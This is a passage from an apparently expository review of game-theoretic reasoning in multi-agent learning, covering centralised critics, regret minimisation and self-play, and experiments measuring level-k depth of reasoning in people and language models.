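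1. The agents act, and the program records everyone's observations, actions and rewards.
2. For each recorded step, the program calculates a target for agent i's critic, y = r_i + γ·Q_i(x′, a′_1, …, a′_N). Here r_i is the reward that i received, γ the discount factor, Q_i the critic's estimate, x′ the agents' next observations, and a′_j the action that agent j's policy would take next.
3. It adjusts the critic to bring its estimate closer to the target.
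4. It adjusts agent i's actor toward actions that the critic rates more highly, given the other agents' recorded actions.

After training, the program discards the critics, and each agent acts on its own observations alone.

The centralised critic still works when opponents change during training because it takes every agent's actions as input, and once those are given, the next state depends only on the environment. It therefore does not have to model the reasoning behind the actions.

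In one of Lowe and colleagues' tests, a speaker saw which of three landmarks was the target and had to direct a listener to it. The listener reached the target 84 percent of the time with MADDPG and 32 percent with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. With DDPG, which has no shared critic, the listener typically learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the speaker got no consistent signal, because it was penalised for a correct message whenever the listener went the wrong way.

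The target in step 2 requires the other agents' real policies. In a second version, agent i learns an *opponent model*, a network trained to assign high probability to agent j's recorded actions, and uses its predictions in place of a′_j in the target. In the speaker and listener task, this version succeeded as often as the original, although the speaker's model of the listener remained noticeably inaccurate. This is plausibly because prediction errors matter only if they change which of the agent's own actions looks best. However, the opponent model learned from j's private observations as well as its actions, and an unfamiliar agent outside a simulator usually won't share those observations.

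According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), few researchers still use MADDPG itself, but many have adopted the centralised critic. Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh (2025) note in *I Know What You Did Last Summer* that most MARL methods leave out explicit opponent models.

### Regret and self-play

An opponent who knows that a player uses fictitious play can exploit that player. Suppose the matcher shows whichever side the mismatcher has shown more often, and heads when the counts are tied. A mismatcher who knows this can alternate, starting with tails. The matcher then also alternates, starting with heads, and loses every round, even though it correctly estimates that the mismatcher shows heads about half the time.

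Regret-based methods protect against this without predicting the opponent. A player's *regret* for an action is how much more the player would have earned by taking that action in every past round. Under a simple rule called regret matching, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. Suppose that in ten rounds the mismatcher has shown heads seven times and the matcher has won twice. The matcher would have won seven rounds by always showing heads and three by always showing tails, so the regrets are 5 and 1, and the matcher now shows heads with probability 5/6.

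In matching pennies, the matcher's expected average regret after t rounds is at most 1/√t, even if the opponent knows the matcher's rule, provided the opponent cannot foresee the random draws. Playing the same side every round would have won at least half the rounds for at least one of the two sides. Over 10,000 rounds, the matcher can therefore expect to win at least 49 percent against any such opponent.

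In *self-play*, a program controls both players and improves their policies against each other. If both minimise regret in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium. To see why, let ū be the first player's average payoff, which is also the second player's average loss. Let p and q be the two players' average strategies. The players' average regrets add up to

[max u(a, q) − ū] + [ū − min u(p, b)] = max u(a, q) − min u(p, b),

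where u is the first player's payoff, the maximum is over the first player's actions a, and the minimum is over the second player's actions b. The right-hand side is the duality gap, so when both regrets approach zero, the gap does too. Neither player needs a belief about what the other is thinking. In a game that isn't zero-sum, the two ū terms generally don't cancel, and low regret no longer implies that the average strategies are near equilibrium.

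*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) applies this idea to games with many moves and hidden information. It keeps separate regrets for each *information set*, a group of situations that look the same to the player about to move. In poker, these situations differ only in the cards the player cannot see. *SpinGPT* (2025) reports that researchers introduced CFR in 2007 and that in 2015 the program Cepheus computed a nearly perfect equilibrium strategy for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

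CFR remains a leading method for poker. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, explain that CFR scales poorly to games with more private information and longer play, where researchers tend to use reinforcement learning in self-play. Their algorithm uses a centralised critic that sees all the hidden information during training. In two-player no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount, their agent played a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program, and won an average of 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand. Fan and Farina do not consider this a decisive win, but their agent used no search during play.

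The clearest recent success is in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors, using only wins and losses as the reward. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

These results show that an agent can play very well without an explicit model of its opponent's reasoning, but not that its policy is an equilibrium. Fan and Farina point out that no general convergence theorem covers their algorithm when neural networks represent the policies, and an agent that beats particular opponents may still have weaknesses that those opponents didn't find.

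### Fixed points without an oracle

Researchers most often compute fixed points in large games through self-play. Like a reflective oracle, self-play is meant to produce policies that are best responses to one another, without a level-0 model or a limit on depth. The program that trains all the policies together keeps them consistent with one another, much as the shared oracle does, but unlike the oracle, it runs on an ordinary computer.

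The oracle's guarantee is much broader, however. Agents that share a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium in any finite game, whereas self-play has comparable guarantees mainly in two-player zero-sum games. Self-play can still produce good results outside that class, as when Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, but the two-player theorem does not explain that success.

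Self-play also lacks a grain of truth about agents from outside the training run. A Bayesian agent with a reflective oracle can learn to predict an unfamiliar agent because its prior covers every computable policy. A self-play agent has trained only against policies from its own training run and normally doesn't revise its policy when it meets a new agent. Lowe and colleagues reduced this dependence on training opponents by training several sub-policies for each agent and choosing one at random in every episode. In competitive tasks, the resulting agents did better than agents with a single policy, but all their training opponents still came from the same process.

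In a two-player zero-sum game, this does little harm, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against anyone. Moon notes that any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, so two separately trained programs are still compatible. In the corridor, by contrast, an agent trained to keep left will collide with one trained to keep right.

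The guarantee doesn't help an agent exploit a weak opponent. Tossing a coin in matching pennies wins only half the rounds on average, even against someone who always shows heads. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, observes that CFR programs do not take advantage of opponents' mistakes as a human would.

### Opponents that adapt, and records that are too short

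A forecaster that conditions on the last move would soon detect that the mismatcher is alternating. But the mismatcher alternates only because it has predicted the matcher's rule, and if the matcher adopts a new rule, the mismatcher can predict that too. The old data then show only how the mismatcher responded to the old rule. An agent that understood why the mismatcher was alternating could anticipate the change in its play, while a forecaster has to lose some rounds before the change appears in its data.

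Albrecht and Stone call changing behaviour "notoriously difficult" to model. Some methods give recent moves more weight or assume the opponent switches between a few fixed policies, but these assumptions can fail when the opponent is also learning. An agent can test whether recent moves still fit its model and switch to a safe strategy if they don't. The test can reject a model, but it can't identify what is wrong with it or how to repair it.

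Prediction from past play is also difficult when the record is short. Each round of matching pennies has four possible outcomes, so a player who conditions on the last five rounds must estimate 1,024 sets of frequencies. A match of 100 rounds would leave most of them with no observations. Level-k reasoning, by contrast, gives a prediction before the first move.

Data from other players can partly make up for a short record. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes Theory of Mind Networks, which learn how a typical agent behaves from data on many agents, then improve their predictions after observing a new agent for a few steps. An equilibrium can also take the place of missing data. Albrecht and Stone describe a poker method that initially predicts equilibrium play, then gradually shifts its forecast toward the opponent's observed frequencies.

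### Whether networks learn about beliefs on their own

A network trained only to predict or to win might learn to represent other agents' beliefs because doing so improves its results. Theory of Mind Networks, which learn from observed behaviour alone, offer some evidence for this: they can infer that an agent who sees only part of a scene holds a false belief. However, that belief is about the world, not about another agent's beliefs.

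Recent systems often supply this kind of knowledge separately. The 2026 coordination paper uses correct labels from the environment to train a separate network to recognise a fixed list of intentions, such as picking up an onion in a cooking game. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego with a separate network for estimating hidden information. These designs don't rely on the knowledge emerging on its own, though they don't show that it wouldn't have.

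Language models can often answer questions about beliefs, but they struggle to act on the answers. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on household tasks in which agents have private information and can communicate only in limited ways. On the hardest tasks, the models answered an average of 45 percent of direct questions about beliefs correctly, yet all seven scored 0 percent for completing the tasks reliably. The benchmark is meant to get harder as models improve, so the zero partly reflects the choice of tasks. A model may also have the beliefs right but fail because it plans or communicates badly. Success would not prove that a model represents nested beliefs either, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of explicit statements about who believes what. Researchers would have to examine a network's internal activity as well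 as its behaviour to find out whether it represents nested beliefs.

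## How deep people and language models reason

A model that includes only two steps of reasoning about others' reasoning loses little accuracy if the players it describes also stop after about two steps. Since the 1990s, economists have measured how many steps people take, and computer scientists now run similar tests on language models. In nearly all of these tests, researchers infer depth from choices, so the result depends on the game as well as the player.

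### Guessing games

Nagel had 67 students play the two-thirds game in groups of 15 to 18. Their first guesses averaged 36.7, with a median of 33. Many were close to 33.3 or 22.2, the guesses for one and two steps of reasoning. Few were close to the guesses for three or more steps, and nobody guessed 0. Another 48 students played with a multiplier of one half, and their first guesses averaged 27.

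The target was 24.5, two thirds of the average guess of 36.7, so a student who took two steps and guessed 22.2 came closer than one who took three. Someone who could reason without limit and knew what the others would do would also have guessed close to the target. Guesses fell over the next three rounds, but Nagel found no sign that the students were thinking more deeply. The typical guess still reflected about two steps of reasoning, starting from the previous round's average.

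A single guess is weak evidence of how a person reasons, since someone may name 33 for many reasons. So in an experiment published in 2006, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford had each of 88 people play 16 different two-person guessing games, without telling them any results between games. Each player had their own range of permitted guesses and their own multiplier, and earned more the closer their guess was to that multiplier times their partner's guess.

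Suppose Ann may guess from 100 to 500 with a multiplier of 0.7, and Bob from 300 to 900 with a multiplier of 1.3. At level 1, Ann expects Bob to guess 600, the middle of his range, so she guesses 420. At level 2, she expects him to guess 390, which is 1.3 times the middle of her own range, so she guesses 273. At level 3, she expects him to guess 546, so she guesses 382. In equilibrium she guesses 210. Each rule produces a different series of guesses across the 16 games.

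Of the 88 people, 43 matched one rule's guess exactly in at least seven games. This many exact matches are very unlikely to be luck, because each game allowed hundreds of different guesses. Twenty of the 43 followed level 1, twelve level 2, three level 3 and eight equilibrium. The other 45 were harder to classify.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ, the average number of reasoning steps in their cognitive hierarchy model, for 24 groups that played guessing games. The median was 1.6, and estimates ranged from about 1 for a group of chief executives to nearly 4 for game theorists. In five sets of other games, τ ran from about 0.7 to 1.7. Their suggested default of 1.5 therefore describes some groups poorly.

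### Measuring depth without a level-0 model

All these estimates assume a particular level 0. Terri Kneeland avoided that assumption in an experiment published in 2015, in which 80 people played four-player games arranged in a ring. Each player's payoff depends on the next player's choice, and player 4's depends on player 1's. Player 4 has one action that is best whatever player 1 does.

Kneeland used two versions of the game that differed only in player 4's payoffs, so player 4's best action was different in each. Everyone played all four positions in both versions. A rational person in position 4 should switch actions between versions. In position 3, a person's own payoffs don't change, so switching makes sense only if they expect player 4 to switch. Switching in position 2 requires believing that player 3 will reason this way, and switching in position 1 requires one more layer of belief.

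Kneeland classified 93 percent of the participants as rational and 71 percent as also believing that others are rational. Requiring another layer of belief reduced the share to 44 percent, and requiring one more reduced it to 22 percent. These participants seem to reason more deeply than those in the guessing games, perhaps because the ring game shows them how each player's payoff depends on another player's choice. The method also assumes that people whose reasoning doesn't reach player 4 will make the same choice in both versions. If they choose at random between equally plausible actions, some will switch by chance.

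In a 2017 comparison, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown tested how well five models predict choices in games that the modeller has not yet seen. They combined ten data sets of people playing two-player games once, fitted each model to part of the data and scored its predictions on the rest. The model that most consistently predicted best was a version of level-k in which players make logit errors and may misjudge how noisy others are. It beat quantal response equilibrium, which also allows for mistakes, so the advantage of finite depth did not come only from allowing for them.

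Some of the fitted parameters took values that made little sense given their intended economic meaning, so a model can predict well without correctly measuring people's depth of reasoning. Wright and Leyton-Brown later found a simpler model, based on the cognitive hierarchy with logit errors, that predicted even better.

### Third-level reasoning in competitive games

People can reason more deeply when the game is easier to follow. Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012), in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, fitted interactive POMDPs to experiments in which two players took turns deciding whether to stop or move on. The payoffs had a fixed sum, so one player's gain was the other's loss.

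A small game of this kind has four possible endings, A to D, which give you a 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 chance of winning, respectively. You choose whether to stop at A or move to B, your opponent chooses whether to stop at B or move to C, and you choose whether to stop at C or move to D. A short-sighted (level-0) opponent at B sees that C is better for them and moves there. You then move to D and win with probability 0.9. A level-1 opponent foresees your last move and stops at B, which leaves you with 0.7. Since stopping at A gives you 0.8, moving to B is better against a level-0 opponent and stopping at A is better against a level-1 opponent. Longer games also allow for a level-2 opponent, who predicts how you will predict their later moves. The best response to that opponent requires third-level reasoning.

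The experimenters told participants that they were playing a person, but the opponent was a program at level 0, 1 or 2. The participants' predictions came to match the type they faced, even at level 2. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the competitive payoffs. Because the payoffs add up to a fixed sum, one player's payoff determines the other's, which makes each ending easier to represent. Competition also discourages kindness and returning favours, which can otherwise hide the reasoning behind a choice.

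The nested models reproduced this behaviour much better than weighted fictitious play, which forecasts from past play. For choices against the level-2 opponent, the nested models' mean squared error was about 0.001, compared with 0.008 for weighted fictitious play and 0.45 for a random model. Against the short-sighted opponent, weighted fictitious play did worse than the random model.

However, the experiment does not show that people start at level 3. Participants faced one type of opponent repeatedly and learned slowly. In the best-fitting models, they gave each new observation only a fraction of the weight that Bayes's rule requires. For people facing the short-sighted opponent, a move nine times as likely under one hypothesis as under another changed the odds by a factor of only about 1.4. Qu and colleagues' result is better evidence of how deeply people can reason after practice than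 of how deeply they reason about a new opponent.

Observers can have trouble telling whether players are modelling each other at all, even in a simple competitive game. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* reports that many children and adults playing matching pennies appeared to reason about their opponent's thinking, but the statistical method also often classified players as just reacting to the previous round.

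### When a person's level changes

If a level measured a stable ability, someone who reasons deeply in one game should reason deeply in another too. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber tested this in a 2015 paper. They had the same people play two-person guessing games, like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford, and games in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other.

People's levels in the guessing games had no correlation with their levels in the undercutting games, so knowing which of two people reached a higher level in one family did not help predict which would in the other. Levels were fairly consistent within one of the families but not within the other, and direct tests of strategic reasoning generally did not predict people's levels. A distribution of levels may still describe a population, but these results make it risky to assume that someone who is "level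 2" in one game will be "level 2" in a new one.

In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta offered an explanation for how many steps of reasoning people take. In their model, each step takes mental effort and has a value that depends on the stakes, and a player stops when the next step would take more effort than it is worth. Suppose the first step takes 2 units of effort and each later step takes twice as much as the one before. A player then takes four steps if each is worth 20 units of effort, and six if each is worth 80.

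The player then considers how far the opponent will go. A player who can reason four steps but expects the opponent to stop after one will act at level 2. If they expect the opponent to go further than four steps, they still act at level 4, because they cannot follow the reasoning any further. Observed depth is therefore the lower of the player's own limit and one more than the depth they expect of the opponent.

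Alaoui and Penta tested this with a version of the 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus of 20 units. The obvious request is 20, so players at levels 1, 2 and 3 ask for 19, 18 and 17. In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, 74 percent of players chose one of these numbers.

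Alaoui and Penta added a bonus of 10 for asking for the same amount as the other player. In the original game, the best response to 11 is 20, so the levels start again from 20. In the new version, the best response to 11 is 11, so the deepest reasoners stay at 11.

The experimenters divided students into two groups, by either field of study or test results, and told them which group their opponent came from. In some rounds, students played against a number that a member of the other group had chosen when playing someone in that member's own group. This changed what the student should think the opponent believed, without changing the opponent's ability. In other rounds, the experimenters raised the main bonus from 20 to 80. When the stakes were higher or the opponent seemed more sophisticated, students' requests moved toward the numbers associated with deeper levels of reasoning. Each student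 played under several conditions, so differences between people cannot explain these shifts.

This is good evidence that a measured level is partly a choice, and it explains why a level estimated at low stakes or against beginners may be too low for higher stakes or stronger opponents. It only partly answers Georganas and colleagues. Ann could reason at a higher level than Bob in one game but not in another if the effort each of them needs differs between games, but the theory gives no way to predict that effort in advance. If the modeller can choose it afresh for each game, the theory can fit almost any pattern of levels.

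### What a language model's level could mean

A language model that names 22.2 in the two-thirds game may have worked out what a level-1 player would do. It may instead have repeated a number from one of the many published accounts of the game. Or it may be able to reason further but expect the other players to name 33.3. These explanations predict different behavior in a new game or against a new opponent.

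Early work focused on making models take more steps. In 2024, a team led by Yadong Zhang proposed K-Level Reasoning and tested it on guessing, auction and negotiation games. In this method, a program prompts the model to predict its opponents' moves from their point of view, then to use those predictions to choose its own move. The program sets the depth, so the method does not measure how deeply a model reasons on its own. Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer and can take these steps without a special program.

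Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, estimated levels from unguided play. They had six models play 15 two-player games for 30 rounds each. Four of the games were classics such as the prisoner's dilemma, and the other eleven were randomly generated. The researchers fitted a level-k model and a Poisson cognitive hierarchy to the choices. The table gives the average level for each model. The last two columns show the results when the model saw a record of earlier rounds and when it first discussed the game with another copy of itself acting as an adviser.

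| Model | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy | Level-k, with record | Level-k, with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.75 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.46 | 0.95 |

These levels are slightly below the usual human estimates, and they hardly varied with the opponent. But the models are now old, and the prompt told them to return only one number, so they could not write out any reasoning. The ranking also depends on the method, with Llama first under level-k and third under the cognitive hierarchy. A record of past moves raised every model's level, though the models may have been forecasting from those moves rather than reasoning about beliefs. Talking to an adviser lowered the level of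 every model except DeepSeek-V3.

Liu and colleagues found that allowing levels above 3 barely improved the fit and concluded that levels 0 to 3 are enough for language models. The choice of games could also explain this result. In a game with two actions, a level-3 player with a single best response must choose the same action as a level-1 or level-2 player. In the prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 defects. Reasoning ten levels deep would not help a model in these games, and the model's choices would not show whether it could reason that deeply.

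### Recall or computation

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that language models reach the standard solutions of famous games by recall. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments or estimated levels of reasoning. In Teo's account, a person's choice equals the standard theory's prediction plus a structured deviation caused by limited mental computation. A language model was trained on worked solutions of the famous games, so it can reproduce the prediction without the deviation. In an unfamiliar game it has to compute the answer, and it should then make different errors from those people make.

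For models that reason at length, Teo expects the available depth to depend on computing budget and how much text the model can handle at once, while working memory and attention limit people. One proposed test is to describe the same game in at least five ways. Human deviations should stay about the same, while answers a model has recalled should change with the wording.

Teo lists 15 studies that compare language models with people. In guessing games, models choose closer to equilibrium than people do, as expected if they recall textbook solutions. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent. This game is among the most common in textbooks, and its standard solution is to defect, so the model was further from the textbook answer than people were. Recall may explain some results, but the published studies do not support it as a general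 explanation of how models play.

In one study on the list, people named lower numbers in a guessing game when playing against language models than against other people. The difference came from their beliefs about the opponent rather than a change in their own ability.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) adds experiments with six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a single round of the two-thirds game, each size's guesses clustered around one or two numbers, whereas human guesses spread over several levels. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, only widened the spread around those numbers.

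Among four of the six model sizes, guesses fell as size increased at three of the five temperatures tested. Four guesses would fall in that order by chance one time in 24, so this is modest evidence that size increases depth. The other two sizes show that a guess can be an unreliable measure of depth. The largest model's guess was 44.4 at every temperature, which is 100 × (2/3)². That is two steps of reasoning from a starting point of 100, but less than one from 50. The guess of the model with 3 billion parameters was 39.2 when Teo stored each parameter with 16 bits, 44.5 with 8 bits, and 0.9, almost the equilibrium, with 4 bits, though coarser rounding is unlikely to have deepened the model's reasoning.

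The second game was a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. In every round, each player divides 20 tokens between themselves and a common pot, and each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player. People start by contributing about half their tokens, then give an average of 0.91 fewer each round. The models' contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest instruction-tuned model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but when Teo announced the final round, it kept contributing at all but one temperature. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level that suits the general type of game, then keeps to it without reasoning through the specific situation.

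The results show that these models failed to adapt during play, but they are weaker evidence about the models' levels of reasoning. A token in the pot returns only 0.4 to its owner, so a player who cares only about their own tokens contributes nothing at every level above 0. Contributing more is a sign of cooperation or confusion, not of shallow reasoning about others. The models are also small by current standards, and Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models stop cooperating in the last round.

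### Games that can separate ten levels

Zhang and Sarkar (2026) address the measurement problem in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. They call a game *level-k distinguishable* up to depth K if every level from 0 to K chooses a different action. Many standard games don't meet this condition. Suppose two players claim shares of five books and get nothing if their claims exceed five. If level 0 claims three, level 1 claims the remaining two and level 2 claims three again, so an observer can't tell level 2 from level 0. Zhang and Sarkar point out that the negotiation game used for K-Level Reasoning has this flaw.

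In the two-thirds game, players at each level choose a different number, but the gaps between these numbers shrink as the levels rise. A level-9 player chooses 1.30 and a level-10 player chooses 0.87, both of which round to 1. A model can also produce the whole series by repeatedly multiplying by two thirds, without considering anyone's beliefs.

In the new game, Ring 11–20, five players sit in a circle and each asks for between 1 and 20. A player gets an extra 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, and an extra 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. Each level assumes that both neighbours are one level below. If they ask for 20, the best response is 17, and the next two levels choose 14 and 11. Against 11, undercutting would pay 8 + 10 = 18, while 18 is exactly 7 more and pays 18 + 3 = 21. The full sequence is

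20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13,

after which it returns to 20. Levels 0 to 9 are all different, and a model that simply keeps subtracting 3 will go wrong at level 4. Zhang and Sarkar also changed the payoffs of three known games so that the levels stay distinct up to 10. In their version of the 11–20 game, players ask for 50 to 70 and earn the larger bonus for asking for 2 less, so the published answer is no longer right.

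They tested four models in two conditions. In the first, they told the model its opponent's reasoning level, from 0 to 9, and checked whether it chose the action one level higher. In the second, they showed the model 30 of the opponent's past moves, with logit noise, and the model had to infer the level itself. The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose the target action at the lowest noise setting.

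| Model | 11–20, told | 11–20, from record | Auction, told | Auction, from record | Demand game, told | Demand game, from record | Ring, told | Ring, from record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 | 90.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 | 80.5 | 91.0 | 18.0 | 86.5 | 0.5 | 86.7 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 14.0 | 88.0 | 2.5 | 71.1 | 65.6 |
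| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 | 14.0 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 41.1 | 61.1 |

When told the opponent's level, three of the models followed chains of up to ten steps with few mistakes. They were probably not just recalling answers, since one game was new and the others had new payoffs. Beliefs about the opponent probably also had little influence on the results, because the prompt supplied them. The results therefore mostly reflect computation, and they suggest that current models can compute far more steps than people usually take. The test does not measure how many steps a model would choose to take against an opponent it knows nothing about.

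Sonnet was within one level of the target in at least 91 percent of trials in every game, so its low scores do not reflect a failure to find best responses. Beyond level 4, it usually stopped one step short, which Zhang and Sarkar traced to the length of the chain it wrote out. Their prompts described opponents in words up to about level 4 and by number above that, so Sonnet may have counted the numbered levels differently.

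Accuracy fell sharply in two of the games when the models had only a record of play. Each model did better in trials where it wrote that the opponent was reasoning about its own choice. Sonnet, for example, chose the target action in 40 percent of these trials and 19 percent of the others. But Sonnet wrote this in only 6 percent of trials, while DeepSeek did so in 66 percent, and Sonnet's overall score was still slightly better. Writing this may accompany good reasoning without causing it.

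The scoring may also partly explain the low figures. In the demand game, two players name numbers from 1 to 20. If the sum is at most 20, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets 80 percent of it and the other gets nothing. Level 0 names 20, and levels 1, 2 and 3 name 19, 18 and 17, so the target against a level-3 opponent is 16. But the opponents in this condition make logit errors. At the lowest noise setting, a level-3 opponent names 17 only about 44 percent of the time, and when it errs, it usually names a lower number. Against that mixture, naming 16 earns 5.7 on average, while naming 13 earns 9.4, the highest average for any number. A model that learned the opponent's behaviour perfectly and maximised its earnings would name 13, which the scoring would count as wrong and classify as level-7 play.

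## Whether adding levels leads to the fixed point

Most people in experiments stop after one or two steps of reasoning, but a designer can make a program take ten or fifty. How close that brings it to equilibrium depends on the game. The two-thirds guessing game is a favourable case because each extra level removes a third of the remaining distance to the equilibrium guess of 0. A level-k player names 50·(2/3)^k, so level 10 names 0.87 and level 22 names less than 0.01. Even so, a small difference in guesses can make a large difference in winnings, since a player who names 0.87 when everyone else names 0 wins nothing.

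Guesses can also approach the equilibrium unevenly as levels are added. In the two-person guessing game between Ann and Bob, Ann aims for 0.7 times Bob's guess, Bob aims for 1.3 times hers, and Bob may not guess below 300. Ann's equilibrium guess is 210. She guesses 210 at level 8 but 288 at level 9, and she guesses 210 at every level only from level 16 on. Her even levels form a chain of responses that starts from the middle of her own range. Her odd levels form another that starts from the middle of Bob's range and takes longer to reach 210.

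Lecture slides from Columbia University note that the steps converge to equilibrium in the guessing game, but not in every game.

### Matching pennies at every depth

Best responses in matching pennies repeat every four levels. If both players show heads at level 0, the matcher shows heads, tails, tails and heads at levels 1 to 4, while the mismatcher shows tails, tails, heads and heads. Level 1,001 therefore makes the same choices as level 1, and no level is closer than the others to the equilibrium, in which each player shows heads half the time.

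Averaging across levels can hide the cycle. Over any four consecutive levels, each player shows heads twice, so a population spread evenly over levels 1 to 4 shows heads half the time. But every member of that population makes a definite choice, is certain of what the opponent will do, and is wrong half the time. A level 0 that picks at random also hides the cycle, because level 1 is then indifferent, and if it also picks at random, so does every level above it. This requires level 0 to choose heads and tails with exactly equal probability. If it shows heads with probability 0.51, level 1 makes definite choices and the cycle begins.

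Noise can remove the cycle. Suppose that each level makes a logit response to the level below, with precision λ, and takes that level's noise into account. Write the matcher's probability of heads as ½ + x and the mismatcher's as ½ + y. The matcher then expects ½ + y from heads and ½ − y from tails, so the logit formula gives heads a probability of

e^(λy) / (e^(λy) + e^(−λy)) = ½ + ½ tanh(λy),

where tanh z is short for (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)). The mismatcher has the opposite aim, so the deviations at the next level are

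x′ = ½ tanh(λy) and y′ = −½ tanh(λx).

Tanh z is always closer to zero than z is, though the two are almost equal near zero. Each new deviation is therefore smaller than λ/2 times the other player's previous one. If λ is below 2, the deviations die out and the levels converge to one half from any level 0. At exactly 2, the deviations still die out, but ever more slowly. If λ is above 2, small deviations grow by a factor of almost λ/2 per level until the tanh curve flattens, and the probabilities settle into a cycle that repeats every four levels. The table gives each player's probability of heads in percent, with the matcher's first.

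| Level | Exact best response | Logit, λ = 1 | Logit, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| 1 | 100, 0 | 73, 27 | 95, 5 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 39, 39 | 6, 6 |
| 3 | 0, 100 | 44, 56 | 7, 93 |
| 4 | 100, 100 | 53, 53 | 93, 93 |
| 5 | 100, 0 | 51, 49 | 93, 7 |

The threshold of 2 applies to payoffs of 1 and 0. Since the precision λ multiplies the payoffs, doubling the prize has the same effect as doubling λ. The levels therefore cycle instead of converging when λ and the prize are large enough in combination. With λ = 1.5, for example, they converge when the prize is 1 and cycle when it is 2.

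Where the levels converge, the limit is a quantal response equilibrium. It coincides with the Nash equilibrium here because heads and tails are worth the same. If a match on tails is worth only 0.5 to the matcher and λ is 1, the levels converge to heads probabilities of 0.55 for the matcher and 0.47 for the mismatcher. In the Nash equilibrium, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.33.

The fixed point exists at every λ, whether or not the levels reach it. A reflective oracle finds it by randomising exactly where no definite answer is stable. The cycling doesn't contradict GR2's stability theorem, which applies to learners that take small steps, whereas each level here moves straight to a full response.

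### The limit of the cognitive hierarchy

Adding levels to a cognitive hierarchy can mean making one player deeper or making the whole population deeper. In the guessing game with τ fixed at 1.5, players at levels 5 and 6 guess 22.5 and 22.4, and guesses at higher levels settle near 22.3. A very deep player's beliefs cover nearly the whole population, whose average guess is 33.5, and two thirds of that is 22.3. Twenty-two percent of the other players are still at level 0, however deeply this player thinks.

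If the population really has this composition, the deepest players forecast it correctly. The result is still not an equilibrium, because the shallower players have wrong beliefs and would change their guesses if they learned the truth. But the limit of 22.3 may be more useful than the equilibrium of 0, since the target in Nagel's first round was 24.5. The limit falls only if the average player reasons through more steps. It is still 10.3 when τ is 5, and it approaches 0 only as τ grows without bound.

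In matching pennies with level 0 at heads and τ at 1.5, the hierarchy stops cycling but doesn't reach the fixed point. Level-1 matchers show heads and level-1 mismatchers show tails. From level 2 on, a matcher expects heads only from level-0 mismatchers, who make up at most 40 percent of the opponents it considers, so it shows tails. A mismatcher expects heads from matchers at levels 0 and 1, who always make up more than half, so it also shows tails. Every player above level 1 therefore shows tails, while the fixed point requires both players to randomise.

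Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, explains why the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models behave so differently. A level-k player's belief about the opponent moves up a level whenever the player does, so it keeps moving away from any fixed distribution of levels. In the cognitive hierarchy model, beliefs converge as the player's level rises. This difference has large effects in a game about knowledge.

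### The email game

The regress also arises when players are unsure what others know. In 1989 Ariel Rubinstein showed that any finite number of layers of knowledge can have a very different effect from common knowledge, which has infinitely many. In Strzalecki's version of Rubinstein's email game, two generals each decide whether to attack an enemy who is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the enemy is weak and both attack, each gets 1. A general who attacks in any other case gets −2, and a general who holds back gets 0.

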